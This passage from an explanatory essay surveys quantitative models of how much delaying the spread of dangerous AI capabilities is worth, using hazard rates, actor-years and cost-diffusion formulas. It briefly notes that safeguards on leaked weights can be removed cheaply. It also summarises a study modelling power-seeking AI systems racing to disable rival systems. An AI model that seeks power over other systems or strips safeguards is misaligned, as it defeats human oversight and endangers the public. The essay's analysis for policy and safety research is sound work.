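# Quantitative models of the value of delaying the spread of dangerous AI capabilities

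## What is being delayed, and what a model of delay must specify

Quantitative models of delay try to estimate the value of the time gained when a restriction slows the spread of a dangerous AI capability. These capabilities are mostly ones that would help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. A developer can keep an AI model with such a capability to itself, sell access only to vetted customers, or train the model to refuse certain requests. A government can control the chips that others would use to build an equivalent. The capability still spreads as rivals catch up or someone steals or copies the AI model. For most restrictions, the practical question is therefore how much the months of delay are worth.

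Most formal models of the value of delay date from 2025 and 2026. They combine borrowed tools (the hazard rate from survival statistics, the discount rate from economics) with inputs that are largely assumptions. Their results depend heavily on whether the modeler assumes that the danger arrives with the first capable actor (a person, group or state able to use the capability) or that it grows with each additional one.

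### Why a restriction buys time

A fixed capability is a specific level of ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws unaided. The frontier is whatever the best current model can do. Reaching the frontier has cost more with each generation of models, while any fixed capability gets cheaper to reach once somebody has reached it.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the fall in cost to better training algorithms and better chips, and distinguish two effects. The access effect lets more actors reach a given level of performance, because reaching it takes less money. The performance effect gives every actor a better model for the same money. In their illustration, a large investor reaches capability X first. Further gains in efficiency then bring X within a moderate budget, but by then the large investor has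 moved well beyond it.

The cost of matching GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2020, appears to have fallen quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing power to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million, and a claim by the vendor Mosaic two years later that it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. The paper also cites an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. None of these figures measures how dangerous the models are.

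People can also obtain a dangerous capability without training a new model. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after researchers could first request it, and Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can often remove its safeguards cheaply. A restriction closes the quickest route, which is to use the first developer's own model, so the resulting delay is the extra time that the slower routes take.

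### Lag and delay

The lag of a capability is the observed time between its first appearance and its availability to some wider group. The delay is the part of the lag that a restriction causes. If a group gets the capability at time T₁ under the restriction and would have got it at T₀ without it, the delay is T₁ − T₀. Modellers can observe T₁ but have to estimate T₀, because it is counterfactual.

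A recent case shows why the difference matters. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a small group of organisations under the name Project Glasswing, and said it had no plan for general release. An article in Just Security argued that this would only delay the spread of such abilities, because OpenAI and Google were likely to develop similar ones and Chinese companies had repeatedly matched American models within months, partly through distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). At least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through a vendor.

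Suppose an equivalent open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, appears eight months after such a launch, the typical gap for open-weight models given in *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026). A criminal who would have bought access on launch day and got past the filters is delayed by the full eight months. A group that avoids hosted models, because the host can watch and ban its customers, would have waited for the download anyway. The restriction delays that group only if it slows the developers imitating the restricted model, for instance by leaving them fewer answers to distil from. If it pushes the download back from month seven to month eight, the delay is one month. A delay model that used the full eight-month lag for this group would overstate the delay caused by the policy by a factor of eight.

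### Hazard rates and discounting

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a harm happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is a constant 1 percent a month, the average wait for the harm is 100 months. After fifty months without the harm, the chance that it happens in the next month is still 1 percent.

Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability that the harm occurs during the period is 1 − e^(−H). A rate of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11.3 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because adding the monthly rates counts more than once the cases in which the harm would have struck in several months. The formula also applies when the rate changes. Six months at 1 percent and six at 3 percent give H = 0.24 and a probability of about 21 percent.

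A restriction might postpone the start of the danger by three months. If the danger ends on a fixed date, say because the vulnerable system goes out of service at the end of the year, nine months of exposure remain, so H falls to 0.09 and the probability to 8.6 percent. If the danger has no end, a hazard of 1 percent a month still leads to the harm eventually, and the restriction only raises the average wait from 100 months to 103. The eventual probability falls only if something ends the exposure or lowers the hazard rate.

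Discounting gives a value to postponing a harm without otherwise changing it. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which later gains and losses get less weight than present ones. At 4 percent a year, a loss of $100 million twelve months from now weighs about as much as a loss of $96 million today, so delaying a certain loss of that size by a year gains roughly $4 million, and delaying it by three months gains about $1 million. At rates like this, postponing a harm that is coming anyway is worth little in itself, so most of the case for delay has to rest on what people do with the time.

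### From societal adaptation to the adaptation buffer

The debate over how to use the time gained by delay began qualitatively. Bernardi and colleagues divided the possible responses to dangerous AI into two families. Capability-modifying interventions, such as staged release, filters on a model's answers and rules on deployment, affect which capabilities developers build and who gets them. Adaptation takes the spread of a capability as given and reduces the damage that follows. Bernardi and colleagues compare the first family to cutting carbon emissions and the second to preparing for a warmer climate, for example by building sea walls. They also describe a causal chain that runs from development through diffusion, use and initial harm to final impact, with adaptation acting on the last three stages.

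The running example is a criminal who uses deceptive emails written by a language model to get into a company's files. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to spot the emails (defence), or plant misleading documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less (remedy). A restriction changes when the hazard starts and how many actors contribute to it, while adaptation changes how much each actor contributes and how bad the outcome is.

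Bernardi and colleagues gave two reasons for not relying on restrictions alone. First, as training costs fall, rules aimed at an absolute level of capability apply to ever smaller developers and might eventually apply to private citizens, which they thought impractical and undesirable. Second, restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. For example, removing a model's knowledge of virology makes it less useful to students of disease as well as to bioterrorists. They presented adaptation as a complement to restriction, but because they defined it with diffusion held fixed, their framework cannot represent the value of slowing diffusion.

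Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, put far more weight on keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Their nonproliferation programme has three parts:

- Compute security means treating advanced chips somewhat like fissile material. A chip might need a fresh cryptographic signature at regular intervals and shut itself down if someone had smuggled it or tampered with it.
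- Information security protects model weights and research ideas against well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders.
- Safeguards on the models themselves include refusal training, filters and identity checks, so that a virologist can get access that an anonymous account cannot.

Their main reason is that nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a terrorist can go on exploiting them indefinitely, whereas a provider can cut off a customer who misuses a hosted model. This matters more for biological weapons, because a pathogen copies itself and one success may be enough. They do not try to keep a rival superpower out, since that could take years and would drive away foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They expect chip controls to reduce smuggling but not stop it.

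Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, answered them in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepted that AI might make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them, but she rejected nonproliferation as the remedy because it targets a fixed capability. She compared this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land because of the traces in the soil. Enforcement becomes more invasive and less effective every year. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, similarly argues that the real nuclear regime was enormously costly and that it was enforceable, to the extent that it was, because weapons depend on enriched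 uranium, a physical bottleneck. Chips are a similar bottleneck for the largest training runs, but a poor one once a capability can run on a gaming computer.

Toner's alternative is the "adaptation buffer", the period between when people can clearly foresee a specific dangerous capability and when it is widely available. Society should use that period to build defences, many of which involve no AI, such as helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She names two ways to lengthen the buffer: limited restrictions, which push back its end, and better forecasting, which brings forward its beginning. Only the restrictions produce delay in the sense used here, because forecasting gives defenders more warning without making any attacker wait. A model that counts time from a capability's first appearance,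 as Ee and Kraprayoon's does, therefore leaves out that extra warning.

She also conceded that the buffer may prove too short. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. A new technique could make models that are already public much better at hacking, with hardly any warning for defenders. Or the defences could be too hard to build. Rob Wiblin pressed this last point when he interviewed her for 80,000 Hours in September 2025, arguing that if amateurs can create new pandemics and no affordable defence exists, nonproliferation may prove to have been the only option. Toner replied that the need for nonproliferation would not make it work, and that people tend to overstate how certain severe misuse is. Her reply is a strong argument against permanent denial but a weaker defence of the buffer, because if nothing useful can happen during the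 wait, a longer wait only postpones the harm.

Toner reads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as wanting to prevent proliferation indefinitely, and she disagrees with that goal. Her disagreement with other supporters of nonproliferation is often smaller. She reports that many of them, when pressed, have a delay of a year or two in mind, and she herself favours holding back open releases for a while. Their remaining disagreement is largely about quantities, namely how long the delay lasts and how much protection people can build during it.

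Ee and Kraprayoon applied the idea to Glasswing and stressed that a buffer helps only if people use it to prepare. They pointed to China's experience with Covid-19, where two years of near-normal life behind closed borders ended in a wave of deaths because the vaccines were weaker and too few old people had taken them. Software has a similar bottleneck, because AI may find flaws faster than people can test and install repairs. Hospitals and water utilities also often lack the staff to use a new tool, even when they are given one. Delay also holds back useful applications, makes a developer's claims harder for outsiders to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

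### Five inputs

Turning this dispute into a calculation requires five inputs, all of which have assumed values in the following example. A developer withholds a hacking model for three months. Without the restriction, ten criminal groups would use it from the first day, and each would add 0.1 percent a month to the hazard of a $1 billion attack on a particular system. That system goes out of service after a year, so the cumulative hazard would be 0.12, as before. Discounting makes little difference over so short a period.

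The modeller first has to specify whom the restriction delays. If it stops all ten groups for three months, the probability of an attack falls from 11.3 to 8.6 percent and the expected loss falls by $27 million. If two of the groups have a stolen copy, the expected loss falls by about $22 million.

The model must next specify the length of the delay the restriction causes, not the total lag. If the groups would have needed two months to find a way in even under general release, the restriction delays them by only one month, and the saving falls to at most about $9 million.

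The result depends on how the danger changes with the number of capable actors. The example assumes that each group adds its own share. If the first group to hold the model creates all of the danger, the two thieves are enough, and keeping the model from the other eight groups does not reduce it.

A model must specify what improves during the delay as carefully as it specifies the delay itself. If defenders use the three months without attacks to halve the hazard for the rest of the year, and could not have done this work while under attack, the probability drops to 4.4 percent and the saving rises to $69 million. If they would have done the same work in the same three months even without the restriction, the saving is $28 million, because the restriction's only effect is to prevent attacks during those months.

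Finally, a model must specify what legitimate users lose by waiting. At $10 million a month, a three-month restriction costs them $30 million. Its benefits cover that cost if the head start made the defensive work possible, and fall slightly short if the work would have happened anyway.

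## Does the danger come with the first capable actor or grow with each one?

The ten criminal groups in the earlier example created per-actor risk, which grows with the number of capable actors and the time for which they hold the capability. First-arrival risk arises once, when the first capable actor appears, and later actors add nothing to it. (Research on slowing the most advanced AI systems draws a related line between state risk, which builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, and step risk, which comes with a transition.)

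### Easy bombs and unlucky experiments

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives examples of both structures but does not put them into equations. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at stopping individuals from committing terrible crimes and at cooperating with one another. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more exposed to small groups.

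Bostrom's best-known case is "easy nukes", a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. One person could hardly destroy civilisation, because it would be difficult to carry hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But in any large population a few people would each destroy a city, out of hatred, for extortion or to see what happens. This is a per-actor risk because the damage grows with the number of people who have the means.

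At the other extreme, he imagines a physics experiment that sets off an unforeseen process and destroys the planet. Nobody has to intend harm, and a second laboratory with the same equipment adds nothing to the danger. He also describes a "safe first strike", in which a handful of states can destroy one another and whoever attacks first survives. Two states are enough to create that danger, which depends much more on their incentives than on how many other states gain the same capability.

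### Counting actor-years

For per-actor risk, let N(t) be the number of capable actors t years after the capability first appears. Suppose that each of them mounts a successful attack at a rate of p per year, independently of the others, so that the hazard rate at time t is p × N(t). Suppose also that defenders complete their defences on a date D, after which attacks fail. The cumulative hazard is then

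H = p × ∫ N(t) dt, taken from 0 to D.

The integral counts actor-years, where one actor-year is one actor holding the capability for one year. As before, the probability of at least one successful attack is 1 − e^(−H).

Now let a restriction postpone every actor by d years while D stays where it was. The number of capable actors at time t becomes N(t − d), and the cumulative hazard falls by

p × ∫ N(t) dt, taken from D − d to D.

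The delay removes p times the actor-years that would have fallen in the last d years before the defences were ready. It removes late actor-years rather than early ones because it shifts the whole curve to the right, pushing the latest part past the date at which attacks stop working. If the number of actors is growing, that part also has the most actors.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Ten actors have the capability at the start, their number grows tenfold a year, p is 1 in 10,000 a year, and defences are complete after three years. The total is 10 × (10³ − 1) / ln 10, or about 4,340 actor-years, which gives H = 0.43 and a probability of about 35 percent. A one-year delay leaves two years of growth before defences are complete, which reduces the total to about 430 actor-years and the probability to about 4 percent. The delay removes the third year, when the number of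 actors would have grown from 1,000 to 10,000 and added about 3,910 actor-years.

Most of that improvement comes from the assumed growth rate. If about 1,450 actors had the capability from the first day and nobody joined them, the risk would again start at 35 percent, but a year's delay would lower it only to 25 percent. With about 430 actors doubling each year, the same delay would lower it to 17 percent. Any claim that a short delay brings a large benefit therefore depends on an assumption about how fast the capability would otherwise spread.

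The value of a year's delay also depends on the attack rate, p. It is greatest when an attack is likely without the delay but unlikely with it. With p at 1 in 1,000, the delay in the original example lowers the risk of an attack from 99 to 35 percent. If p were 1 in 100, an attack would be almost certain without the delay and still 99 percent likely with it. If p were 1 in a million, the delay would cut the risk tenfold, but only from 0.4 to 0.04 percent.

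All of these figures hold only if D stays fixed. If defenders start work only when the capability appears, or slow down because they expect an extra year, they also finish a year later. The restriction then delays the 4,340 actor-years by a year without reducing them.

### Sotos and the lifetime of civilisations

An earlier version of this calculation comes from the search for extraterrestrial life. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modelled how long a civilisation would last once many of its members could end it. He assumed that E independent people, groups or states each have the technology to do so and use it with probability P in a given year. The civilisation survives for y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey), and its median survival time is about 0.7 / (EP) years, which halves when the number of holders doubles.

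For nuclear weapons, Sotos set E at about two, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biology, he used a stand-in, the number of people who had written articles that PubMed indexed under "genetic techniques" over eight years. There were more than 1.5 million, of whom about 180,000 had written five or more. The counts measure people with related training, and Sotos accepted that far fewer were actually engineering organisms. P is an assumption throughout. With 10,000 holders and a P of 1 in 10 million, the chance of civilization ending reaches 1 percent after about ten years. With a million holders, P would have to be below 1 in a billion to keep the risk that low, which he thought might be impossible given human nature.

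His main model keeps E constant, but an appendix lets it grow. The exponent Ey then becomes accumulated entity-years, the same quantity as the actor-years above. If E grows by 1 percent a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190.

Sotos also assumed that a single use is enough to end the civilisation. Bostrom didn't specify how many destructive people it would take, because nobody knows how powerful a future technology will be. It might take one or several hundred, and he suggested treating each factor of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would then lower this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. On a logarithmic scale, halving covers about a third of a factor of ten, and the range spans several factors of ten.

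Bostrom's reasoning also makes delay look less effective. In the invented example, a year's delay leaves 1,000 capable actors instead of 10,000 at the end of the third year. If the number needed for disaster could lie anywhere in a range of six orders of magnitude that includes both figures, the delay lowers the probability of disaster by about 17 percentage points, compared with 31 under the simple formula. His argument also covers the extreme case in which one willing person anywhere is enough to cause disaster. In that case, shrinking the dangerous group achieves little unless it can be reduced to zero.

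### When the first arrival is the danger

First-arrival risk is the probability q that the first capable actor's arrival causes the harm, and it does not depend on N(t). A restriction lowers this risk only if it postpones the first arrival and q falls in the meantime. If q starts at 35 percent and halves every two years as people prepare, a one-year delay lowers it to 35 × 2^(−1/2), or about 25 percent. If q stays the same, the delay postpones any harm but does not make it less likely.

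The table shows how a one-year restriction affects the invented example under each structure. Defences against per-actor risk are complete after three years in every row.

| Who has to wait an extra year | Per-actor risk | First-arrival risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 35% | 35% |
| Everybody | 4% | 25% |
| Everybody except the first ten actors | 4% | 35% |
| Only those who would have arrived in the first year | 35% | 25% |

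If the risk is per-actor, exempting the first ten actors from the delay barely reduces its benefit, because ten actors for one year add only ten actor-years. Under first-arrival risk, the same exemption removes the whole benefit. Delaying only the 100 actors who would have had the capability by the end of the first year removes just 100 of the 4,340 actor-years, one year for each actor, but under first-arrival risk it achieves the full fall in q.

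Many proposed restrictions on dangerous AI capabilities resemble the third row. Vetted access, protection of model weights and export controls on chips all leave the leading developer with the capability. They therefore do nothing about a danger that the leading developer creates by building it, though they might be very effective against a growing population of criminals.

Bostrom uses a variation on a historical case to show why q might fall over time. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but further calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1 percent chance of ignition and ten more years of study could have settled the matter. Waiting would then have been very valuable, because the scientists would have learned whether the test was safe. But the project's leaders,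 who would have had to do the waiting, also feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and they might have accepted the 1 percent risk.

A careful first actor may not be enough either. Bostrom notes that its caution helps only if it isn't followed by a rush of careless actors with the same technology, or if somebody has made the world safer by the time they arrive. If every newcomer repeats the dangerous experiment with its own chance of disaster, the total risk grows with the number of actors.

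Slowing the followers could even make things worse. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein studied a case in which the capable actors are AI systems that seek power, and asked whether the first would disable the rest. In their model, it succeeds if it can prepare an attack in less time than the second system's lag plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. In one illustration, the attack time averages 30, the lag 15 and the defence time 3, with some random variation in each, and the chance that a single system prevails is about 0.3 percent. Doubling only the average lag, to 30, raises that chance to about 75 percent.

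Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively regard a single dominant system as the more dangerous outcome. They argue that if one system in ten shares human values, a single winner has a one-in-ten chance of sharing them, while a large population would include some systems on humanity's side. They accept that persistent conflict among many systems could be worse, which would reverse their advice. Their subject differs considerably from the misuse of hacking tools or biology, and their inputs are illustrative. But their example shows that delaying followers longer can be harmful when those followers would have kept the first actor in check.

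### If defences never come

Delay can have very little value under either structure. Bostrom calls the world permanently vulnerable if no protective technology is possible and people never lose the dangerous technology. Nobody can then assign a value to D, and if the number of actors holds steady or grows, the harm eventually happens.

In that case, the delay has value only because of discounting. Postponing every possible date of the loss by d years multiplies its present value by e^(−rd), where r is the discount rate. At a 5 percent rate, a one-year delay multiplies it by 0.951, a reduction of 4.9 percent. The percentage is the same whether the loss would have come soon or late, and whether the first actor or the ten-thousandth causes it, as long as the restriction delays all actors equally.

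If a catastrophe is large enough, 4.9 percent of the loss is still an enormous sum. But in the invented example, where defences were complete after three years, a year's delay removed almost nine-tenths of the probability of harm. Nearly all the value of that delay came from the fact that attacks would stop working once the defences were complete. Bostrom mentions that many people would prefer an unavoidable disaster to happen when they and their loved ones may no longer be alive, but that preference gives little reason to want a delay of only a year.

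Sotos gave several reasons for pessimism about whether defences against biological attacks will ever come. Enough of a remedy has to reach people before an attack takes hold, which means detecting and identifying the agent, then developing, testing, making and distributing perhaps billions of doses. The authorities also have to decide in time to use it. Different attacks may need different defences, so a civilisation could close one vulnerability after another and remain exposed throughout. If there were a million possible attacks and each took a year to counter, it would be exposed for a million years.

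Sotos called these considerations speculative, and they apply to threats that could end a civilisation. They matter less for a fixed capability such as finding flaws in existing software, where owners have a known set of programs to repair and might eventually finish. A realistic D might also be partial, with defences that cut p to a tenth of its former level. The delay then removes actor-years at the high attack rate and adds some at the low one, so it keeps most of its value as long as the two rates differ greatly.

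### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

N(t) counts all capable actors equally, although a government laboratory and a lone amateur differ greatly in what they can do. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether deliberate biological attacks are a greater danger from the many people with few resources or from a few people with many resources.

*Who Should We Fear More* models an attack as a chain of independent steps that must all succeed. The chance of success at each step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. The paper finds that the person or group behind a release would probably still be powerful, but that weaker actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

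Some invented numbers show why. Suppose 100 strong actors each have a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, and a million weak actors each have a 10% chance. If everyone tries once and there are five steps, about 59 strong actors and 10 weak ones complete all five. Removing one step raises those numbers to about 66 and 100. The strong actors gain little because they would usually have completed the missing step anyway, while the number of successful weak actors grows tenfold. An AI system that reliably got weak actors through one step would have the same effect as removing it, and a restriction that kept the system from them for a year would keep the step in place for that year.

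This assumes that the steps are equally hard. Sandberg and Nelson found that when they are not, the hardest step is the main limit on what actors can achieve. Help with the easier steps then adds few capable actors.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argued that biology does have one overwhelmingly difficult step. Whether a new organism spreads depends mainly on the environment it enters, so nobody can predict it from the design alone, and the necessary testing would be slow and expensive. He estimated that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. He also doubted that AI would help much, because what is missing is real-world data. He concluded that only well-resourced groups that intend harm could cause a global biological catastrophe, and that governments should spend less effort controlling access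 for large numbers of people and more on detecting a few big programmes.

If Montague is right, N(t) for a global pandemic is small and grows slowly, so restricting what amateurs can ask an AI model removes few actor-years. But his multiples are judgements, and his argument covers only new agents with very large effects, not smaller attacks. He also presents his paper as a correction of Sandberg and Nelson, who he says attribute most of the danger to small actors, though their abstract does so only when the chain is short.

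Others still expect most of the risk to come from the many people and groups who would want to cause a catastrophe if the means became widely available. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this view and therefore favours measures such as screening DNA orders and better safeguards on AI models. It attributes the rarity and weakness of past bioterrorism mostly to technological limits. By contrast, in a passage Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson complain that AI companies concentrate on the lone terrorist with a virus, which leaves threats from states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined.

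The historical record cannot settle the disagreement, because few people had the means to attack during the period it covers. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses case studies and expert judgement to turn test results into risk estimates, but such estimates still need a figure for how many people would attempt an attack.

### States first, individuals later

A capability can move from one structure to the other as it spreads. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) described the world's vulnerability as a spectrum. By 1960 the great powers could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, but doing so took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. By 2026, he argued, smaller actors could plausibly use bioengineering to cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

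Sotos suggested handling such a mixture by giving each group its own E and P and adding up the contributions. A term for the first arrival can be added just as easily. If the first state to get the capability creates a one-off risk q, and individuals then add a cumulative hazard H, the total probability of harm is 1 − (1 − q) × e^(−H). If q is 10 percent and H alone gives a 35 percent risk, as in the earlier example, the total is about 42 percent. Delaying everyone but the first ten actors by a year lowers it to 14 percent. No restriction on later actors can bring it below 10 percent, because the first state has already created that much risk.

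Some measures are also practical only in the early period. Bostrom points out that a dangerous technology may at first need specialised equipment and training, so that for several years only the staff of a particular type of laboratory can use it. Vetting applicants for those jobs could help considerably during that time, whereas nobody can vet the general public. He sees this period as a chance to put more lasting protections in place before the technology becomes easy to use. Nielsen is less hopeful about the timing, because institutions usually build society-wide defences slowly and new threats may arrive as fast as technology advances. A delay that keeps a capability among a few identifiable actors is therefore worth more than an equal delay after thousands have it, provided that somebody uses the time.

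### Attackers who act alike

The per-actor formula assumes that actors decide independently. But real attackers read the same instructions, share ideologies and copy one another, so if one is inclined to attack, others are more likely to be too.

In the invented example, suppose there is a 90 percent chance that nobody will attack and a 10 percent chance that every capable actor attacks at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the probability of an attack within three years is now about 10 percent instead of 35, and a one-year delay lowers it to about 3.5 percent. The delay therefore reduces the probability by 6 percentage points instead of 31, because much of the expected number of attacks comes from a world in which several happen. If all the actors made the same decision, ten thousand of them would be no more likely to produce an attack than one, so delay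 would help only if it postponed the first capable actor.

Sotos remarked that variation in P around its average could only make survival less likely. That is true when the actors differ in a known way, since one actor who is certain to attack is enough to end everything. It is false when the uncertainty is about a rate that all the actors share, as in the example just given. These calculations also concern the probability of at least one attack. If damage adds up across attacks, the expected number of attacks matters, and correlation doesn't change that number.

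### An attack that wakes the defenders

In Sotos's model, everything ends with the first attack. But many attacks on computer networks and most past attacks with biological agents have been survivable, and a survivable attack can change both p and D. Bostrom observes that once somebody has destroyed a city by an easy method, everybody is thinking about that method, which would tend to raise p. He also expects the political will to attempt drastic countermeasures to appear after the first few explosions. Nielsen similarly says of AI that major disasters would radically change which safety measures seem realistic.

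If defenders act only after an attack, D depends on the date of the attack. A restriction that delays every actor by a year then delays both the first attack and the defences by a year, so the saving is again only the 4.9 percent that comes from discounting.

Slowing the growth in the number of actors works differently, by limiting how many more can join in before defences are complete. Suppose the number starts low and grows tenfold a year, and defences are complete six months after the first attack. On average, about two more attacks happen in those six months. If the number only doubles each year, the average is about 0.4. Neither figure depends on p, because a higher attack rate brings the first attack forward to a time when there are fewer actors.

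A restriction could therefore be worth having even though everyone expects society to do nothing until something goes wrong, as long as it slows the capability's spread as well as delaying its first appearance. This depends on people being able to learn from the first attack. If that attack does most of the damage, as Sotos assumed, the defences have to be ready beforehand.

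## How quickly followers erode a lead

The invented examples so far have used assumed growth rates for the number of capable actors. The actual rate depends on how quickly a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce and how much followers can learn from whoever had it first.

### Who meets a new danger first

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, money turns into performance in two steps. Hardware converts dollars into computation, and algorithms convert computation into performance. If i is the amount spent on training, performance is

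p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h stands for the hardware and f_a for the algorithms. Both improve over time. The access effect is the resulting fall in i for a fixed p, and the performance effect is the rise in p for a fixed i. The fall in cost can be steep. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

If the cost of reaching a given capability halves every h months, an actor with 1/k of the first developer's budget can afford it after h × log₂(k) months. If the cost halves every year, a company with a sixteenth of the budget waits four years and an enthusiast with a thousandth waits about ten. The wait grows when leaders spend more. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, more than 20 times as much as GPT-3, so a follower whose budget stayed the same had to wait for more than four extra halvings. Leaders also publish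 less about their methods than they used to, which slows the fall in cost for everyone else.

Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the largest investors to reach most dangerous capabilities first, because such capabilities probably require high performance. Together, the two effects produce both risk structures described earlier. A few large companies may create a first-arrival risk with each new frontier capability, while the per-actor risk from older capabilities grows as more actors gain them. Rules for the largest developers mainly address the first-arrival risk.

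The rule that the biggest spender reaches a capability first has exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took roughly a thousandth of the computation that GPT-3 did, so a modest laboratory could conceivably be the first to build a dangerous biological tool. A large developer may also release a model without noticing what it can do, giving thousands of people the capability before anyone knows it exists. The formula for the lag does not apply to anyone who obtains a finished model's weights.

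### Defending with a newer model

If leaders stay ahead, their newest models might find and fix the weaknesses that criminals could exploit with older models. Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest that large investors could offer such tools for computer security. They add that these companies can run more copies of a model, and run them faster, which would help even if the model stopped improving. If this defense worked reliably, the spread of older capabilities would matter much less.

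A defender with a better model still has to find nearly every flaw. Suppose a program contains 20 flaws that a criminal's older model could find, and a newer model leads to the repair of each one with a probability of 95 percent. The chance that at least one flaw survives is 64 percent. If the probability of repair rises to 99 percent, that chance falls to 18 percent. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* starts from the same asymmetry between a bank that repairs the flaws it discovers and an attacker who needs only one. Early access gives the bank time, but its effort depends on how much of the harm it would have to pay for. An attacker who expects the repairs also has a reason to act sooner.

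A leader may also lose its advantage when performance reaches a ceiling, because followers catch up once the leader has no room left to improve. Programs that recognise handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress has hardly mattered since. In software, such a ceiling might favour defenders, since a model that finds practically every flaw in a program leaves nothing for an equally good model to exploit, provided the owners have installed the repairs.

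The argument for defending with newer models is fairly good for existing software but poor for new biological agents. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker model. Even if a cure were found, the delays Sotos described in making and distributing it would remain.

### When more actors can afford a capability

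Lower costs add a capable actor only if someone wants the capability at the new price. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a framework from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) assumes that each actor weighs a capability's value against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth having, but the number that authorities will tolerate may not change. Enforcement then has to stop the rest from acquiring it, so controls can weaken without any change in policy. Controls fail only if several conditions hold at once, and policy can influence most of them.

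In an example with invented numbers, a capability costs $10 million to acquire, and 20 actors want it at that price. The cost halves every year, and each halving doubles the number of actors who want the capability. The authorities accept ten holders and can stop another 150, so they reach their limit after three years, when 160 actors want it.

If the acquisition cost halves every year, a control that doubles it extends the authorities' lead by one year, from three years to four. Quadrupling the cost extends the lead to five years, and each additional year requires another doubling. If the cost halved every six months, doubling it would add only six months. The time gained therefore depends as much on the trend in costs as on the strength of the control.

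Cheaper enforcement can gain more time. If the acquisition cost is unchanged and the cost of enforcement starts at the same level but rises with the square root of the number of actors to stop, the original budget lasts nearly seven years. Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. The cost of checks at a few suppliers might scale in roughly this way, because each check covers all of a supplier's customers, but the square root is only a convenient assumption.

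Higher costs mainly discourage actors for whom the capability was barely worth having. A government that values it at $1 billion will pay $20 million almost as readily as $10 million. Controls that raise costs therefore do little to reduce first-arrival risk from a determined state. They can do more to reduce per-actor risk, though some of the people they deter would never have attacked anyone, and the number of willing buyers does not measure how many are dangerous.

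Sytsma suggests using the time gained to build defences and to control the other materials and resources needed to cause harm, since these may stay scarce even after the models are widely available. For a biological weapon, they could include synthetic DNA.

Raising costs can also backfire. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models users who choose between channels that society can monitor and channels that it cannot, based on relative cost. If identity checks make a hosted model less convenient while a good enough open-weight model is free, some customers will switch to the download, which is harder to govern.

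### Catching a leader that has stopped

The argument for defending with newer models assumes that the leader keeps advancing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines how long a leader stays ahead if it halts, for instance because its government has paused development on safety grounds. The follower's monthly progress has two parts:

progress = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level).

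The follower's own research depends on its computing power and on how much its existing models help with that research. The other term is diffusion, the knowledge that passes from the leader to the follower, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month.

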